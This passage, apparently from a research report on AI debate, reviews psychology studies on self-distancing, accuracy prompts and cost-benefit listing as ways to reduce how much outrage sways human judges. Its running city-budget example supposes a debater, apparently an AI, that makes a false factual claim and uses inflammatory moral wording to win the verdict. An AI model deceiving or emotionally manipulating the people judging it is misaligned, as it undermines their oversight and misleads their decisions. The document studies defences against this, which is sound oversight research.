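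People can also make the same change of language in writing. Michel-Kröhler, Kaurin and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Distancing as a Strategy to Regulate Affect and Aggressive Behavior in Athletes*, gave athletes two short writing exercises before a competitive game. An athlete who would normally wonder "Why am I so angry?" learned to ask "Why is she so angry?" about herself. The researchers then counted pronouns to check whether people had followed the instruction. In a longer version, from a preregistered experiment on quarrels with partners, friends and relatives, people wrote down their stream of thoughts using "you", "he", "she" or "they" and their own name as much as possible. They had to write at least 480 characters, or about 80 words, before they could continue. Grossmann (2021) tested third-person diaries as training in wise reasoning, and they worked better than diaries written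 in the first person or with no instruction about pronouns.

### Why a change of viewpoint might help

The usual explanation comes from the psychologists Özlem Ayduk and Ethan Kross. According to *Adaptive Reflection on Negative Emotional Experiences*, a review of their theory and a rival one, they began by distinguishing hot and cool ways of representing an event. A hot representation sets off an automatic urge to approach or avoid, while a cool one takes more effort and helps a person hold that urge back. Ayduk and Kross then distinguished the viewpoint people take when thinking about an event from the content of their thoughts.

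A judge can recount an event, going over what happened and how it felt, or reconstrue it, finding a new way to understand it. In the city debate, a judge who recounts repeats "puts a price on children," while one who reconstrues might notice that both options spend the same $10 million. In theory, taking an observer's view leads to less recounting and more reconstruing, and the anger fades because the event means something different to the judge.

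That second step is doubtful. In *Effects of positive reappraisal and self-distancing*, about 380 people reflected on everyday negative events. Those who took a distanced view felt further from the event than those who relived it (d = 0.50), but they reported no more reconstruing and slightly more recounting (d = 0.24). If debate judges responded the same way, they would feel more detached but still repeat A's best line to themselves.

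Another explanation, from construal level theory, is that distance makes people think more abstractly, about the gist of a situation instead of its details. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested this with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions and found little support for it. Distance in time had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations where the original experiment had found 0.92, and distance in space had an effect of 0.04 where the original had found 0.55. People thought no more abstractly about unlikely events than about likely ones. Social distance seemed to make people think less abstractly, but the effect disappeared when the researchers corrected for a flaw in the answer options. None of these experiments had people step back from their own feelings, so they count against the explanation more than against the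 technique.

Distanced self-talk may also work because it takes little effort. *An event-related potential investigation of distanced self-talk* (2022) recorded brain activity in 67 people as they reflected on their feelings about unpleasant pictures. Distanced self-talk lowered a signal of emotional arousal without raising a signal of preparatory mental work, as an earlier experiment also found. That would suit a judge who needs to concentrate on a long technical transcript. But the mechanism is so unsettled that nobody can predict from theory which of a judge's reactions will fade.

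### What it does to anger

Mischkowski and colleagues have the most relevant evidence on fresh anger. Their 94 students tried to solve 14 hard anagrams in 7 seconds each while listening to intense classical music. An experimenter kept interrupting over an intercom to tell them to speak up, and finally asked whether they couldn't follow directions. According to Healio's *'Self-distancing' effective at reducing anger in the moment*, 30 students then replayed the scene from an observer's view, 28 relived it through their own eyes and 36 replayed it with no instruction about viewpoint. Those who took the observer's view reported less anger than the others (p < 0.05) and completed word fragments in ways that suggested fewer aggressive thoughts (p < 0.01).

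In a second experiment, with 86 students in the three groups, the insults seemed to come from a fellow student. The students then played a reaction game against that person, and the winner chose how long and how loud a blast of noise the loser would hear. Students who had taken the observer's view chose milder blasts than those in either of the other groups (p < 0.001).

These experiments are especially useful because they included a group that, like a judge in an ordinary debate, had no instructions about viewpoint. But the groups were small. An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, far larger than the averages from the wider literature. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they do find. To detect an effect of 0.2 just as reliably, a tester would need about 390 people in each group.

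Michel-Kröhler and colleagues found a similar pattern in 40 competitive athletes, who played a reaction game against a fictitious opponent. They were less aggressive and reported fewer negative feelings in the 30 rounds they played from a distanced viewpoint than in the 30 they played from an immersed one. Each athlete received both instructions, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected.

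Research on distanced self-talk covers more people, though much of it concerns anxiety. *Self-talk as a regulatory mechanism* (Kross and colleagues, 2014) reports seven studies with 585 people. When people had to give a speech or make a good first impression, those who used their own name instead of "I" in their self-talk felt less distress, and raters scored their performance higher. *Does Distanced Self-Talk Facilitate Emotion Regulation* (Orvell and colleagues, 2021) describes two larger experiments on past and future bad experiences, ranging from mild to intense. Distanced self-talk reduced emotional reactions across the range, including among emotionally vulnerable people.

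Some careful experiments have found weaker effects. In the preregistered experiment on quarrels, 355 people wrote about a conflict that had left them angry, upset or disappointed. Third-person writers felt more serene afterwards, but their negative feelings fell no further than those of first-person writers. This is discouraging for debate, since a judge would be doing much the same task. In *Pain From a Distance* (Gunnarsson and Agerström, 2024), 292 people talked to themselves while enduring painful cold, and third-person self-talk made little difference to their pain or distress. That result matters less here because physical pain is very different from outrage.

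### How large the effect is on average

In three meta-analyses, the average effect of self-distancing on emotion ranged from small to medium. One covered 48 studies and found that self-distancing weakened emotional responses by g = 0.26 (95% CI 0.15 to 0.36). Combining a mental picture with words worked better than a picture alone or a change of pronouns alone. The simplest version, which only replaces "I" with a name, is therefore probably one of the weaker ones.

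*Emotion Regulation by Psychological Distance and Level of Abstraction* (Moran and Eyal, 2022) gives a higher figure, g = 0.52 across 230 comparisons. The average was 0.64 for basic emotions, which usually include anger and disgust, and 0.29 for emotions such as guilt that depend on how people see themselves. Outrage seems to belong with the basic emotions, although, unlike anger at a loud noise, it also involves a judgment about right and wrong.

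Murdoch, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *The effectiveness of self-distanced versus self-immersed reflections among adults*, found the smallest effect. They pooled 25 experiments in which 2,397 adults reflected on a past stressful event. Taking a distanced view had an advantage of g = 0.19, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.33. After assessing the quality of the evidence, including its risk of bias, they concluded that the benefit was uncertain.

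All of these averages are too high if researchers didn't publish experiments that found no effect. Murdoch and colleagues searched a database of dissertations as well as the usual journal indexes, which should have turned up some of those experiments, and they arrived at the lowest figure. Publication bias could be inflating the other two. There is particular reason to doubt Moran and Eyal's 0.52. They framed their analysis in terms of construal level theory, and Calderon and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis in that field that found a medium-sized effect of distance on abstract thinking. When Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the data with a correction for publication bias, that effect fell to nearly zero. The earlier meta-analysis concerned abstraction rather than emotion, so Moran and Eyal's figure may hold up better.

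Many experiments compare stepping back with deliberately reliving the event. If reliving an event makes people angrier, this comparison exaggerates the benefit of self-distancing. A comparison with no instruction is more relevant to a debate, and *Unpacking reappraisal*, a review with its own meta-analysis, found that distancing still reduced negative feelings in that comparison.

Planning for an effect of about 0.2 seems sensible. The average judge given the instruction would then be calmer than about 58% of judges without it, where 50% would mean that the instruction did nothing. That estimate is for feelings, but the outrage shift depends on verdicts, which may change less.

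### Calmer people are not always more lenient

*Punish or Protect?* (Weidman, Sowden and colleagues, 2019) reports a case in which self-distancing made people stricter. In ten studies with 2,847 people, participants imagined seeing someone commit an offense and said how they would respond. They were more protective of people close to them than of others, especially when the offense was a severe theft or sexual harassment. Self-distancing reduced this protectiveness for severe offenses, but not for mild ones.

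Walter Sowden, one of the researchers, explains the procedure in SPSP's *When Push Comes to Shove, Loyalty Trumps Justice*. A police officer asks whether you saw anything, and you think about what to do using your own name. People who did this were more likely to say they would tell the truth about a friend's serious crime. Participants had thought a friend's crime was no less wrong than a stranger's, but that lying would be best for the friend and for themselves. So distancing seems to have reduced the influence of personal ties without changing how wrong people thought the crime was, and it might do the same for a judge with ties to one side of a debate.

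The loyalty that self-distancing is supposed to weaken varies by culture. Earlier research on protecting friends and relatives had all taken place in the United States. In *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others*, Baldwin, Berg and colleagues compared Americans and Japanese in four studies with 2,688 people, though they did not test self-distancing. On a six-point scale of how likely people were to lie to the police for someone close, Americans averaged 4.51 and Japanese 3.56. For someone more distant, the averages were 3.45 and 3.15. A self-distancing instruction that works on American judges may therefore have less loyalty to correct in Japanese judges.

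Baldwin and colleagues also found a more direct way to reduce protectiveness. They asked 941 Americans to imagine a colony on another planet. Some read that the colonists make decisions by considering the whole colony's interests, and others read that the colonists consider themselves and their friends. The first group was 0.36 points less protective on the same scale. Plainly telling a judge with divided loyalties whose interests count may reduce protectiveness as much as any change of viewpoint.

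In experiments by Gainsburg and colleagues, self-distancing had a less welcome effect, making people slightly less generous. Participants played the dictator game, in which one person alone decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Across three experiments with 774 people, those who thought about the decision using their own name kept an average of $7.30 out of $10, compared with $6.78 for those who used "I" (d = 0.20).

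| Experiment | People | Kept, using "I" | Kept, using own name | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a laboratory | 141 | $5.54 | $6.28 | 0.35 |
| Online | 398 | $7.38 | $7.46 | 0.04 |
| Online, with writing (scaled to $10) | 235 | $7.43 | $8.17 | 0.31 |

The largest of the three found practically no effect. In the writing experiment, raters scored what people wrote without knowing which instruction each person had received. Participants who used their own name wrote less about other people and moral considerations such as fairness. The reduced attention to morality statistically accounted for 37% of the difference in money kept.

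This could be a serious problem for a debate procedure. In the city's case, A's debater misuses the moral principle "never put a price on a child", and a judge who thinks less about principles may be harder to provoke with it. But "don't hide crash tests in which the barriers failed" is also a moral principle. If distancing makes the judge think less about both, it will shrink the outrage shift but also weaken the judge's response to a real fraud.

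The evidence for reduced moral focus is thin, however. It comes from one experiment, and the confidence interval for its role in the result only just excludes zero. The researchers also excluded 61 people for not following the writing instruction, all from the group told to use their own names. That is about four in ten of the group if recruits were split evenly. Those who remained may have differed from the comparison group in ways other than the pronouns they used. The exclusions also suggest that many judges would ignore an instruction to write about themselves by name.

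The results about money and friends are hard to reconcile. Gainsburg and colleagues propose that distance helps people do whatever is rational in their situation. That means keeping money in the dictator game but contributing in a public goods game, where everyone can gain from cooperation. Earlier research had linked distanced self-talk with more cooperation in that game. But the participants who imagined a friend's crime thought lying was in their own interest, and distancing made them less willing to lie. One could reply that lying to the police is risky, but an explanation that can fit either result doesn't help much in predicting what a debate judge will do.

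*Self-distancing regulates the effect of incidental anger (vs. fear) on affective decision-making* (Mayiwar, Hærem and Løhre, 2024) used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from several decks and gradually learn which ones lose money. Self-distancing changed how incidental anger, which is anger unrelated to the task, affected people's choices compared with fear. This is relevant to a judge who arrives already angry about something else. But unlike a debate, the card game has no accused party and gives prompt feedback about mistakes.

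### The judge is already an outsider

In most of this research, people distance themselves from their own troubles, such as an insult, a quarrel or a speech they have to give. A debate judge is a third party. Nobody has insulted the judge, and the money belongs to the city.

The difference matters because outsiders may already have much of what self-distancing provides. Grossmann and Kross, in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, ran three experiments with 693 people and found that people reasoned more wisely about someone else's problems than about their own. They were readier to recognize the limits of their knowledge, to consider other people's perspectives, and to see the importance of compromise and future change. Self-distancing eliminated the gap. It made people as wise about their own problems as they were about other people's, and a debate judge is dealing with other people's problems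 from the start. (Some of that wisdom would be wasted here anyway, since a judge who must choose A or B can't compromise.)

On the other hand, someone with no stake in a dispute can still lack distance from their own anger about it. The trial judges in the courtroom experiments had no stake in the visa case or the marijuana case, yet their feelings seem to have affected their rulings. The outsider's advantage is also unreliable. Mayiwar, in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, ran four preregistered experiments with professionals and found almost no difference between the risks they took for themselves and for others.

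Two of the experiments above come closer to the judge's position. In one, people reacted to unpleasant pictures rather than to their own lives, and distanced self-talk lowered their arousal. In the other, participants imagined witnessing a friend commit a crime, though they had a tie to the offender. No experiment has tested self-distancing on people who are angry at one of two strangers arguing in front of them.

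An outsider's moral reactions may also differ from a victim's in more than intensity. In another of Baldwin and colleagues' studies, Japanese participants were more protective of a close offender when they imagined being the victim than when they imagined watching. *Up Close & Personal* also notes that experiments on distance in general have had mixed results.

### Which reactions can a judge step back from?

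Taking an outsider's view could plausibly reduce a judge's anger at a debater, because the judge can picture themselves at a desk, reading a line and getting angry, which gives them a scene and a person to observe. It is more likely to help if the debater has drawn the judge into the dispute. For example, if A's debater writes that "anyone who votes for B is putting a price on children," the accusation extends to the judge, who is then in much the same position as the student with the intercom. But the judge may also feel some guilt, and Moran and Eyal found that distance reduces emotions of that kind less.

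Self-distancing is even better suited to anger left over from a quarrel at breakfast, because the judge took part in the quarrel. Judges could do the exercise before they open the transcript.

Loyalty to a group is another candidate, since a judge who works for a children's charity may feel that a vote for B would betray colleagues. Besides the research on friends who commit crimes, Gainsburg and colleagues cite work by Kross and Grossmann in which people who reflected from a distance expressed less extreme political views and were more willing to join a discussion group with members of both parties. These results are encouraging, but joining a discussion is easier than ruling against one's own side.

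Self-distancing can't do much to correct a false belief. A judge who wrongly believes that the manufacturer supplied the barrier figures can view their anger as an outsider would and still hold that belief.

Taking an outsider's view also shouldn't change the judge's values. A sincere belief that children should come first is a view about the case, not a passing reaction to how A's debater worded it. Compassion for the people affected should be protected too. In one series of experiments, people judged identical outcomes as less unjust when they happened to others who were far away than to others who were close. An instruction that distances the judge from the 2 children and the 8 adults could make both groups matter less, which is a poor way to decide between them.

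### An instruction for the city debate

The following could appear after the last statement and before the vote, with software filling in the judge's first name.

> Picture Maria from the doorway as she sits at her desk and reads this debate. In three or four sentences, write which line provoked her strongest reaction and what she feels, using "Maria" or "she" and never "I". Then name the disputed fact that matters most to the verdict, and write what Maria would need to see to settle it. Step back only from her reaction, not from the people this decision affects.

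| Phrase | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| "Picture Maria from the doorway" | The observer's view that Mischkowski and colleagues tested, moved from the scene of an insult to the scene of reading. Nobody has tested it in that form. |
| "Which line provoked the strongest reaction" | The request to analyze one's feelings from a distance, in the same experiments. Asking for a particular line is an addition. |
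| "using 'Maria' or 'she' and never 'I'" | The self-talk experiments by Kross and colleagues and Orvell and colleagues. |
| "write what she feels" | The stronger average effect of combining pictures with words in the meta-analysis of 48 studies. The preregistered experiment on quarrels is evidence against it. |
| "what Maria would need to see to settle it" | Reasoning, not a self-distancing experiment. It directs the judge from the feeling to the evidence. |
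| "Step back only from her reaction" | A precaution against the reduced moral focus that Gainsburg and colleagues found. Nobody knows whether it works. |

In the city's case, the disputed fact would probably be who supplied the barrier figures. The instruction lets the judge choose the fact because naming it would point the judge to A's false claim, and in a real debate the designer won't know which claim is false. The instruction also avoids asking "What should Maria do?", the question that Gainsburg and colleagues' participants asked themselves before keeping more of the money.

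Software can count how often "I" appears in the answer and ask the judge to try again. But a tester should keep the verdicts of judges who never comply, because dropping them from one group would repeat the problem with the 61 exclusions. The tester also needs one comparison group that answers the same questions in the first person and another that votes without answering them. Without the second group, an apparent benefit of the outsider's view might only be due to writing "I am furious" making the first-person judges angrier.

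## Reminding the judge to attend to accuracy

A judge can step back from their anger and still believe that the manufacturer supplied the barrier figures. An accuracy prompt addresses that kind of belief by directing the judge's attention to whether a claim is true, which takes a few seconds. Psychologists have studied these prompts mainly as a way to reduce the sharing of false news on social media, so hardly any of the evidence concerns moral verdicts.

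### The inattention account

Most social media users say it is important to share only accurate news, and when asked, they can often tell true headlines from false ones quite well. Yet they are almost as willing to share false headlines as true ones. According to the inattention account, people care about the truth but don't think about it when deciding what to share, because the setting draws their attention to other things, such as what their friends will like. If so, a reminder about accuracy should be enough, without any teaching or persuasion.

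According to a downes.ca summary of this research, the researchers estimate that inattention accounts for about half of decisions to share misinformation, and inability to recognize it for less than a third. Inability is probably a larger problem in AI debate, which is meant for questions that judges can't check for themselves.

In the most tested form of accuracy prompt, people rate the accuracy of a single headline before they see the ones they might share. Other prompts give tips for thinking critically, or a reminder that most people value accuracy. A more demanding version asks people to explain how they know that a claim is true or false. *Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online* identifies a variety of forms that work. None of these prompts identifies false claims, so they suit a debate, where the designer doesn't know which claims are false.

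### What prompts do to sharing

The research group behind many of these experiments pooled 20 that it had run in the United States between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. It included every experiment that met its criteria, whatever the result. Some participants received an accuracy prompt, and all of them then rated how likely they were to share true and false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average for false headlines was 0.341 without a prompt and 0.309 with one. The group's pooled estimate was a 10% reduction in willingness to share false headlines. Willingness to share true headlines barely changed.

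Researchers usually report discernment, which is how much more often a person accepts or shares true claims than false ones. The prompts raised discernment by 72%, but the gap between true and false headlines started at only about 5 points out of 100, so the gain was less than 4 points.

Accuracy prompts had two limits in the pooled data that matter for judges. In the eight experiments that included attention checks, the prompts had no detectable benefit for the third of participants who failed most of the checks. The prompts also reduced sharing most for headlines that other people had rated as implausible (the correlation between a headline's perceived accuracy and the prompt's effect on it was 0.77), so they do little about falsehoods that sound true.

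The international results fit that pattern. In *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, 34,286 participants each saw 10 true and 10 false headlines about COVID-19. A prompt reduced the sharing of false claims by 9.4%, according to *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024). Prompts did not improve sharing in the countries where people were more inclined to believe the misinformation, according to the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*.

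Researchers have also disagreed about whether accuracy prompts work on people with strong political loyalties. In 2022 a group including Sander van der Linden wrote that the prompts had little to no effect on Republicans. He and his colleagues then entered an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents in a dispute design and carry out together, with Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and others who had found that prompts work. Cameron Martel led the resulting analysis, *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024), which covers 21 experiments with 27,828 people. The two camps ran 70 versions of the analysis, varying choices such as how to define a conservative and whom to exclude.

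The researchers agreed that prompts improve discernment among Republicans and conservatives, because the effect appeared in all 70 versions of the analysis. They disagreed about whether the effect is smaller than among Democrats. The difference was significant in half the versions, and also for the common prompt that has people rate one headline. Fleischman (2024), in *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides*, gives the reduction in sharing falsehoods as 3.3% to 14.6% among Republicans and 7.6% to 19.1% among Democrats. Those ranges overlap considerably, so a designer could reasonably expect a partisan judge to benefit, but perhaps less than a neutral one.

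Inattention is probably only one of several obstacles to good discernment. *Combating misinformation* describes a test of nine prominent interventions on 33,233 Americans in the same setting. A wide variety of them, working through different psychological mechanisms, improved discernment both when people judged accuracy and when they decided what to share. The improvement in judging accuracy is encouraging for anyone who wants to improve verdicts.

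### Smaller effects outside the survey

Lin and Pennycook report two trials that delivered accuracy prompts as advertisements and tracked what people posted, rather than asking what they would share. Researchers at Meta ran one on Facebook with about 33 million users, and an academic team ran the other on Twitter.

| Trial and group | Misinformation shared, compared with no prompt |
|---|---|
| Facebook, recent sharers, first hour | 2.6% lower |
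| Facebook, recent sharers, three weeks | No detectable change |
| Twitter, recent sharers, everyone assigned to the prompts | 3.7% lower |
| Twitter, recent sharers, those the prompts reached | 6.3% lower |
| Twitter, users who had not shared any recently | No detectable change |

The Facebook figures measure the chance of sharing any misinformation, and the Twitter figures measure the amount of low-quality content. The 3.7% and 6.3% figures come from the same three experiments, which had 75,763 users. Only about 60% of the users assigned to the prompts saw one, so the average over all assigned users understates the effect on those who did.

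A fourth Twitter experiment, with 81,290 users who had not recently shared misinformation, found no effect from accuracy prompts, and the four experiments together show no significant effect. Lin and Pennycook argue that a prompt can only help people who would otherwise have shared something false. That's reasonable, but it means the benefit depends on reaching those people.

Accuracy prompts should show smaller effects in the field than in surveys, because users can scroll past an advertisement and automated ratings of misinformation are noisy. A debate judge is more like a survey participant, since the procedure can require the judge to answer the prompt before voting.

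Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tested a 30-second video that teaches people to recognize emotional manipulation, rather than an accuracy prompt. They found no clear effect in two other Twitter campaigns, which drew on 967,640 accounts. The video is closer to what a debate judge needs than a general reminder about accuracy, so a clear result would have been valuable.

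Only roughly 7.5% of the sample could have benefited from the video, because Twitter's privacy rules limited its targeting to a random 30% or so of the accounts the researchers supplied, and only about a quarter of those users saw a video. If the video had cut the sharing of unreliable news by 6% among the people who saw it, the sample's average would have fallen by less than half a percent. The campaigns are therefore weak evidence either way.

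Roozenbeek and colleagues also found that measuring over different periods, such as an hour or a day, could produce significant effects in opposite directions from the same data. This is a reason for some caution about the Facebook result, which appears in the first hour but not over three weeks.

It is also unclear how quickly a prompt wears off. In the pooled survey experiments, the benefit was somewhat larger for the first four headlines but lasted through sessions of 20 to 30. An exploratory analysis by other researchers suggested that a prompt helps only with the few posts right after it. Facebook users saw about three prompts in three weeks, too few to have a detectable effect over the whole period. Twitter users saw about three a day, drawn from 50 different videos, and the effect showed no sign of weakening during the campaigns.

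For a debate, this favors showing the prompt just before each vote and varying its wording. A judge who sees the same sentence in 200 debates will probably stop reading it.

### Does an outraged person want to be accurate?

An accuracy prompt relies on people's wish to be accurate, but outrage may give them other aims. McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, argue that sharing an outrageous story can show loyalty to a group or announce a moral stance, whether or not the story is true. Someone caught sharing a false story can say they only meant that it was "outrageous if true."

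McLoughlin and colleagues examined more than 400,000 Facebook links in three datasets. Links that drew more angry reactions also had more shares from people who had not opened them. The association was stronger for misinformation sources than for trustworthy ones, but in two of the three datasets the difference was tiny (coefficients of 0.33 against 0.31, and 0.31 against 0.30). Other emotional reactions showed a similar pattern. McLoughlin and colleagues did not test an accuracy prompt; they inferred from how people share links that such prompts may not work well against outrage.

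Their two experiments are more useful for thinking about judges. In one, 730 people were more willing to share headlines that provoked strong outrage, whether the headlines were true or false. In the other, 745 people rated the accuracy of headlines. They could tell true headlines from false ones, and outrage did not significantly affect how well. Outrage may therefore change what people do with a claim more than whether they believe it. But the second experiment's estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval includes a loss of more than half of people's ability to tell true from false.

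If verdicts are anonymous, defenders of accuracy prompts can fairly argue that a debate judge has no followers to impress and gains nothing by signaling loyalty, so fewer motives should compete with the wish to be accurate. But a judge whose colleagues at a children's charity will see the vote still has a reason to signal loyalty.

But the reply also weakens the case for using a prompt at all. Prompts improve what people share by reminding them to use knowledge they would otherwise leave unused. A debate judge has already been asked which side is right, and one who is trying to answer that question may gain little from a reminder that truth matters.

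Some research on judging, as distinct from sharing, supports this worry. In *Trust issues*, a study of how adolescents decide which websites to trust, a prompt did not affect whether they withheld trust from sites with errors, but it did make the older ones more likely to share accurate sites and less likely to share inaccurate ones. In another experiment, researchers tried to make conservative Republicans value accuracy more by appealing to their political identity. The message did not significantly change how accurate they thought true or false headlines were.

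An accuracy prompt may still be useful, because a debate verdict isn't simply a rating of accuracy. Even with no audience, a judge in the city's case might think the barrier figures are probably sound and still vote for A to condemn the side that "puts a price on children." *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders* gives a reason to doubt that a prompt would stop this. In that experiment, 1,524 people scrolled through a mock newsfeed. Rating one headline for accuracy beforehand cut their sharing of false news by 8.8% but had no detectable effect on what they "liked." The researchers suggest that a like may have more to do with expressing feeling or agreement. A vote cast in anger may resemble a like more than a share.

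### Prompting people who are already hostile

*Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment* (Calianos, Seo and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing a prompt on angry people. The analysis covered 785 Americans who share political news. Each played two rounds of a money game with a supposed supporter of the opposing party, who gave them either $8 or nothing each time and cited their politics as a reason. Half then rated the accuracy of one headline, and everyone said how likely they were to share true and false political headlines.

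The prompt raised discernment by 0.14 on a six-point scale. The gain was 0.12 among people whose partner had given them nothing and 0.15 among those whose partner had been generous. The difference between these gains has a margin of error of about 0.25 either way, so the experiment cannot rule out that hostility canceled the prompt's benefit. The game also moved feelings toward the parties by only 0.15 of a standard deviation, far short of outrage.

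Even the overall benefit is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests Calianos and colleagues ran. It also disappears in the broader group they had originally planned to analyze, which includes people who never share political news.

*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes an experiment by Xue and colleagues with 1,393 people. Negative emotional messages made health misinformation more credible, while an accuracy label encouraged people to verify claims and made them less inclined to share them. Pretus (2023), however, found that far-right partisans did not respond to accuracy prompts on posts about sacred values. A's debater also appeals to a sacred value, but those partisans are an extreme group, and the adversarial collaboration found at least some benefit among conservatives in general.

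### Paying people to be right

If a reminder doesn't motivate judges enough, a designer could pay them for correct answers. In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, some participants could earn up to $1 for correctly judging whether 16 political headlines were true. In the first experiment, payment raised the average score from 10.4 to 11.0. It also reduced partisan bias by 31%, mostly because participants accepted more of the true headlines that favored the other party (52% when paid, 38% when not). A judge who is angry at B's side similarly needs to become more willing to believe B's debater when the debater says something true.

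Paying people to identify headlines that their political allies would like made them less accurate. Rewarding debate judges for voting with the majority could have a similar effect, by directing their attention to what other judges will find persuasive.

An unpaid version of the incentive had part of the same effect. Participants read that most people value accuracy and that sharing falsehoods damages a person's reputation, and the researchers promised them feedback on their answers. Their acceptance of true headlines favoring the other party rose from 35% to 44%, but overall discernment did not improve significantly. Promising judges feedback would be cheap wherever the right answer eventually becomes known.

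Paying people to be accurate narrows partisan differences less when the claims are new to them, as they usually are in a debate. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) asked 1,344 conservatives and liberals to assess 20 political statements they had not seen before. Even with payments of up to $1.50 per statement, 66% to 78% of the partisan difference in their answers remained, according to Linköping University's *Sincerely misled*. Many people who believed convenient falsehoods seem to have done so sincerely, and neither payment nor a reminder to be accurate does much to correct a sincere mistake.

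Paying judges for accuracy also requires someone to know the right answer, and AI debate is meant for questions where nobody does. A designer could mix in practice debates with known answers and pay judges for getting those right, without telling them which debates those are. This wouldn't work for a question like whether to save 2 children or 8 adults, because no answer key can settle it.

### The prompt in the city debate

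Reminding the judge in the city's case that accuracy matters would tell them little they don't already know. Asking about the claims in dispute seems more promising. The researchers who pooled the 20 experiments excluded experiments in which people rated the accuracy of every headline they might share, because asking about each one changes sharing dramatically. The prompt could read as follows.

> Which factual claim by either side matters most to your verdict? How likely is it to be true, and which passage in the transcript supports your answer?

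The accuracy reminder, like the self-distancing instruction, lets the judge choose the claim, and it doesn't single out emotional claims as especially suspect. *Good news or bad news* reports an experiment in which high school students read that positive content is more likely to be false. This reduced their willingness to share misinformation by a relatively large amount, but it also made them slightly less willing to share true information. A similar warning about outrage might shrink the outrage shift but make judges slower to respond to a real fraud.

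If B's debater has quoted the road agency's report, a judge who answers the question has a good chance of finding the quotation and rejecting A's claim. If neither side has produced a document, the judge can only guess, and a false story about a company supplying its own figures sounds plausible. The prompt is therefore much more useful when the rules require debaters to provide evidence a judge can check.

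Catching A's false claim might not change the outrage shift, because the claim appears in both the plain and the outraged wording. Suppose that checking it lowers support for A from 40% to 34% after the plain wording and from 58% to 52% after the outraged wording. The judges are better informed, but outrage still raises support for A by 18 points. The shift shrinks only if anger had made the claim easier to believe, leaving angry judges with more to correct. If support fell to 36% and 49% instead, the shift would be 13 points. No experiment has tested which of these happens.

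The accuracy prompt does little to counter the line about putting a price on children. A judge who checks the line may notice that both options cost the same $10 million, but the prompt doesn't help the judge decide whether saving 8 adults is worth more than saving 2 children.

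## Asking for costs and benefits before the verdict

A cost-benefit prompt has the judge list each option's consequences. In the city's case, this addresses a comparison that an accuracy prompt doesn't help with, because a judge who has settled every disputed fact still has to weigh 2 children against 8 adults.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and others have argued that such a list corrects judgments driven by a vivid harm. According to *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, an online guide, saving 1,000 lives feels about the same as saving 10, and one identifiable victim can move people more than 100 statistical ones. A's debater only has to make the judge picture a sick child, while the 8 adults can't be pictured because nobody knows which people the barriers would save. A form with a line for the number of people saved at least shows the judge that there are 8 of them.

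### When the weighing itself offends

The prompt could also provoke the outrage it is meant to reduce. Fiske and Tetlock's *Taboo Trade-offs* observes that people asked to put a monetary value on their children or their loyalty to their country find the question morally offensive, not just hard to answer. A judge who has read that B's side "puts a price on children" may feel that filling in the form means doing the same.

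In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) measured this reaction among members of campus political groups. The students rated ordinary purchases, such as food or a house, and illegal sales, such as those of votes and human organs. The illegal sales averaged 4.48 for outrage on a 1-to-7 scale, and the ordinary purchases averaged 2.68. Libertarians hardly minded either kind, so the reaction depends on who is judging.

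Reading about the sales also seems to have made some students want to reaffirm their values. Tetlock and colleagues asked students how willing they were to campaign against a proposal to legalize the buying and selling of adoption rights. Mainstream liberals averaged 5.68 out of 7 if they had already read the list of sales and 4.35 if they had not yet read it. Mainstream conservatives averaged 5.46 and 4.48. A judge who has just written down what it costs to save a child might also vote for A to reaffirm their values, although this is a guess.

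In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager. In some versions, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or on equipment and salaries. In others, he had one liver and had to choose which of two sick boys would get it. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it difficult and took a long time. The numbers below are readers' average outrage at his decision, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

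| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny or money: saved Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Johnny or money: kept the money | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny or another boy: saved Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Johnny or another boy: saved the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Readers were angrier at Robert when he took a long time to choose between a child and money, even if he saved the child. When the choice was between two children, taking a long time made them less angry. Psychologists call this second kind of choice a tragic tradeoff because both sides are sacred.

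The city's choice is tragic in this sense because the city will spend the $10 million either way and is only choosing whom to save. A form that makes this clear in its first line has a fair chance of avoiding the taboo. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo tradeoff once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. This suggests the form could work, but debaters can redescribe choices too, and a judge might accept a false description as readily as a true one. Participants in the hospital experiment judged someone else's deliberation, so it's uncertain how judges would feel about their own.

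### Putting the other harm in view

In joint evaluation, people judge two options side by side instead of one at a time. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2002) argue that people who judge moral and legal cases in isolation produce a pattern of outcomes that they would reject if they saw it as a whole. They think this happens mainly because people compare a case with others in the same category of harm. Someone thinking about a sick child, for example, would compare the case with those of other sick children and might never think of road deaths. They illustrate the problem with an experiment on punitive damages and how much people would pay for public goods.

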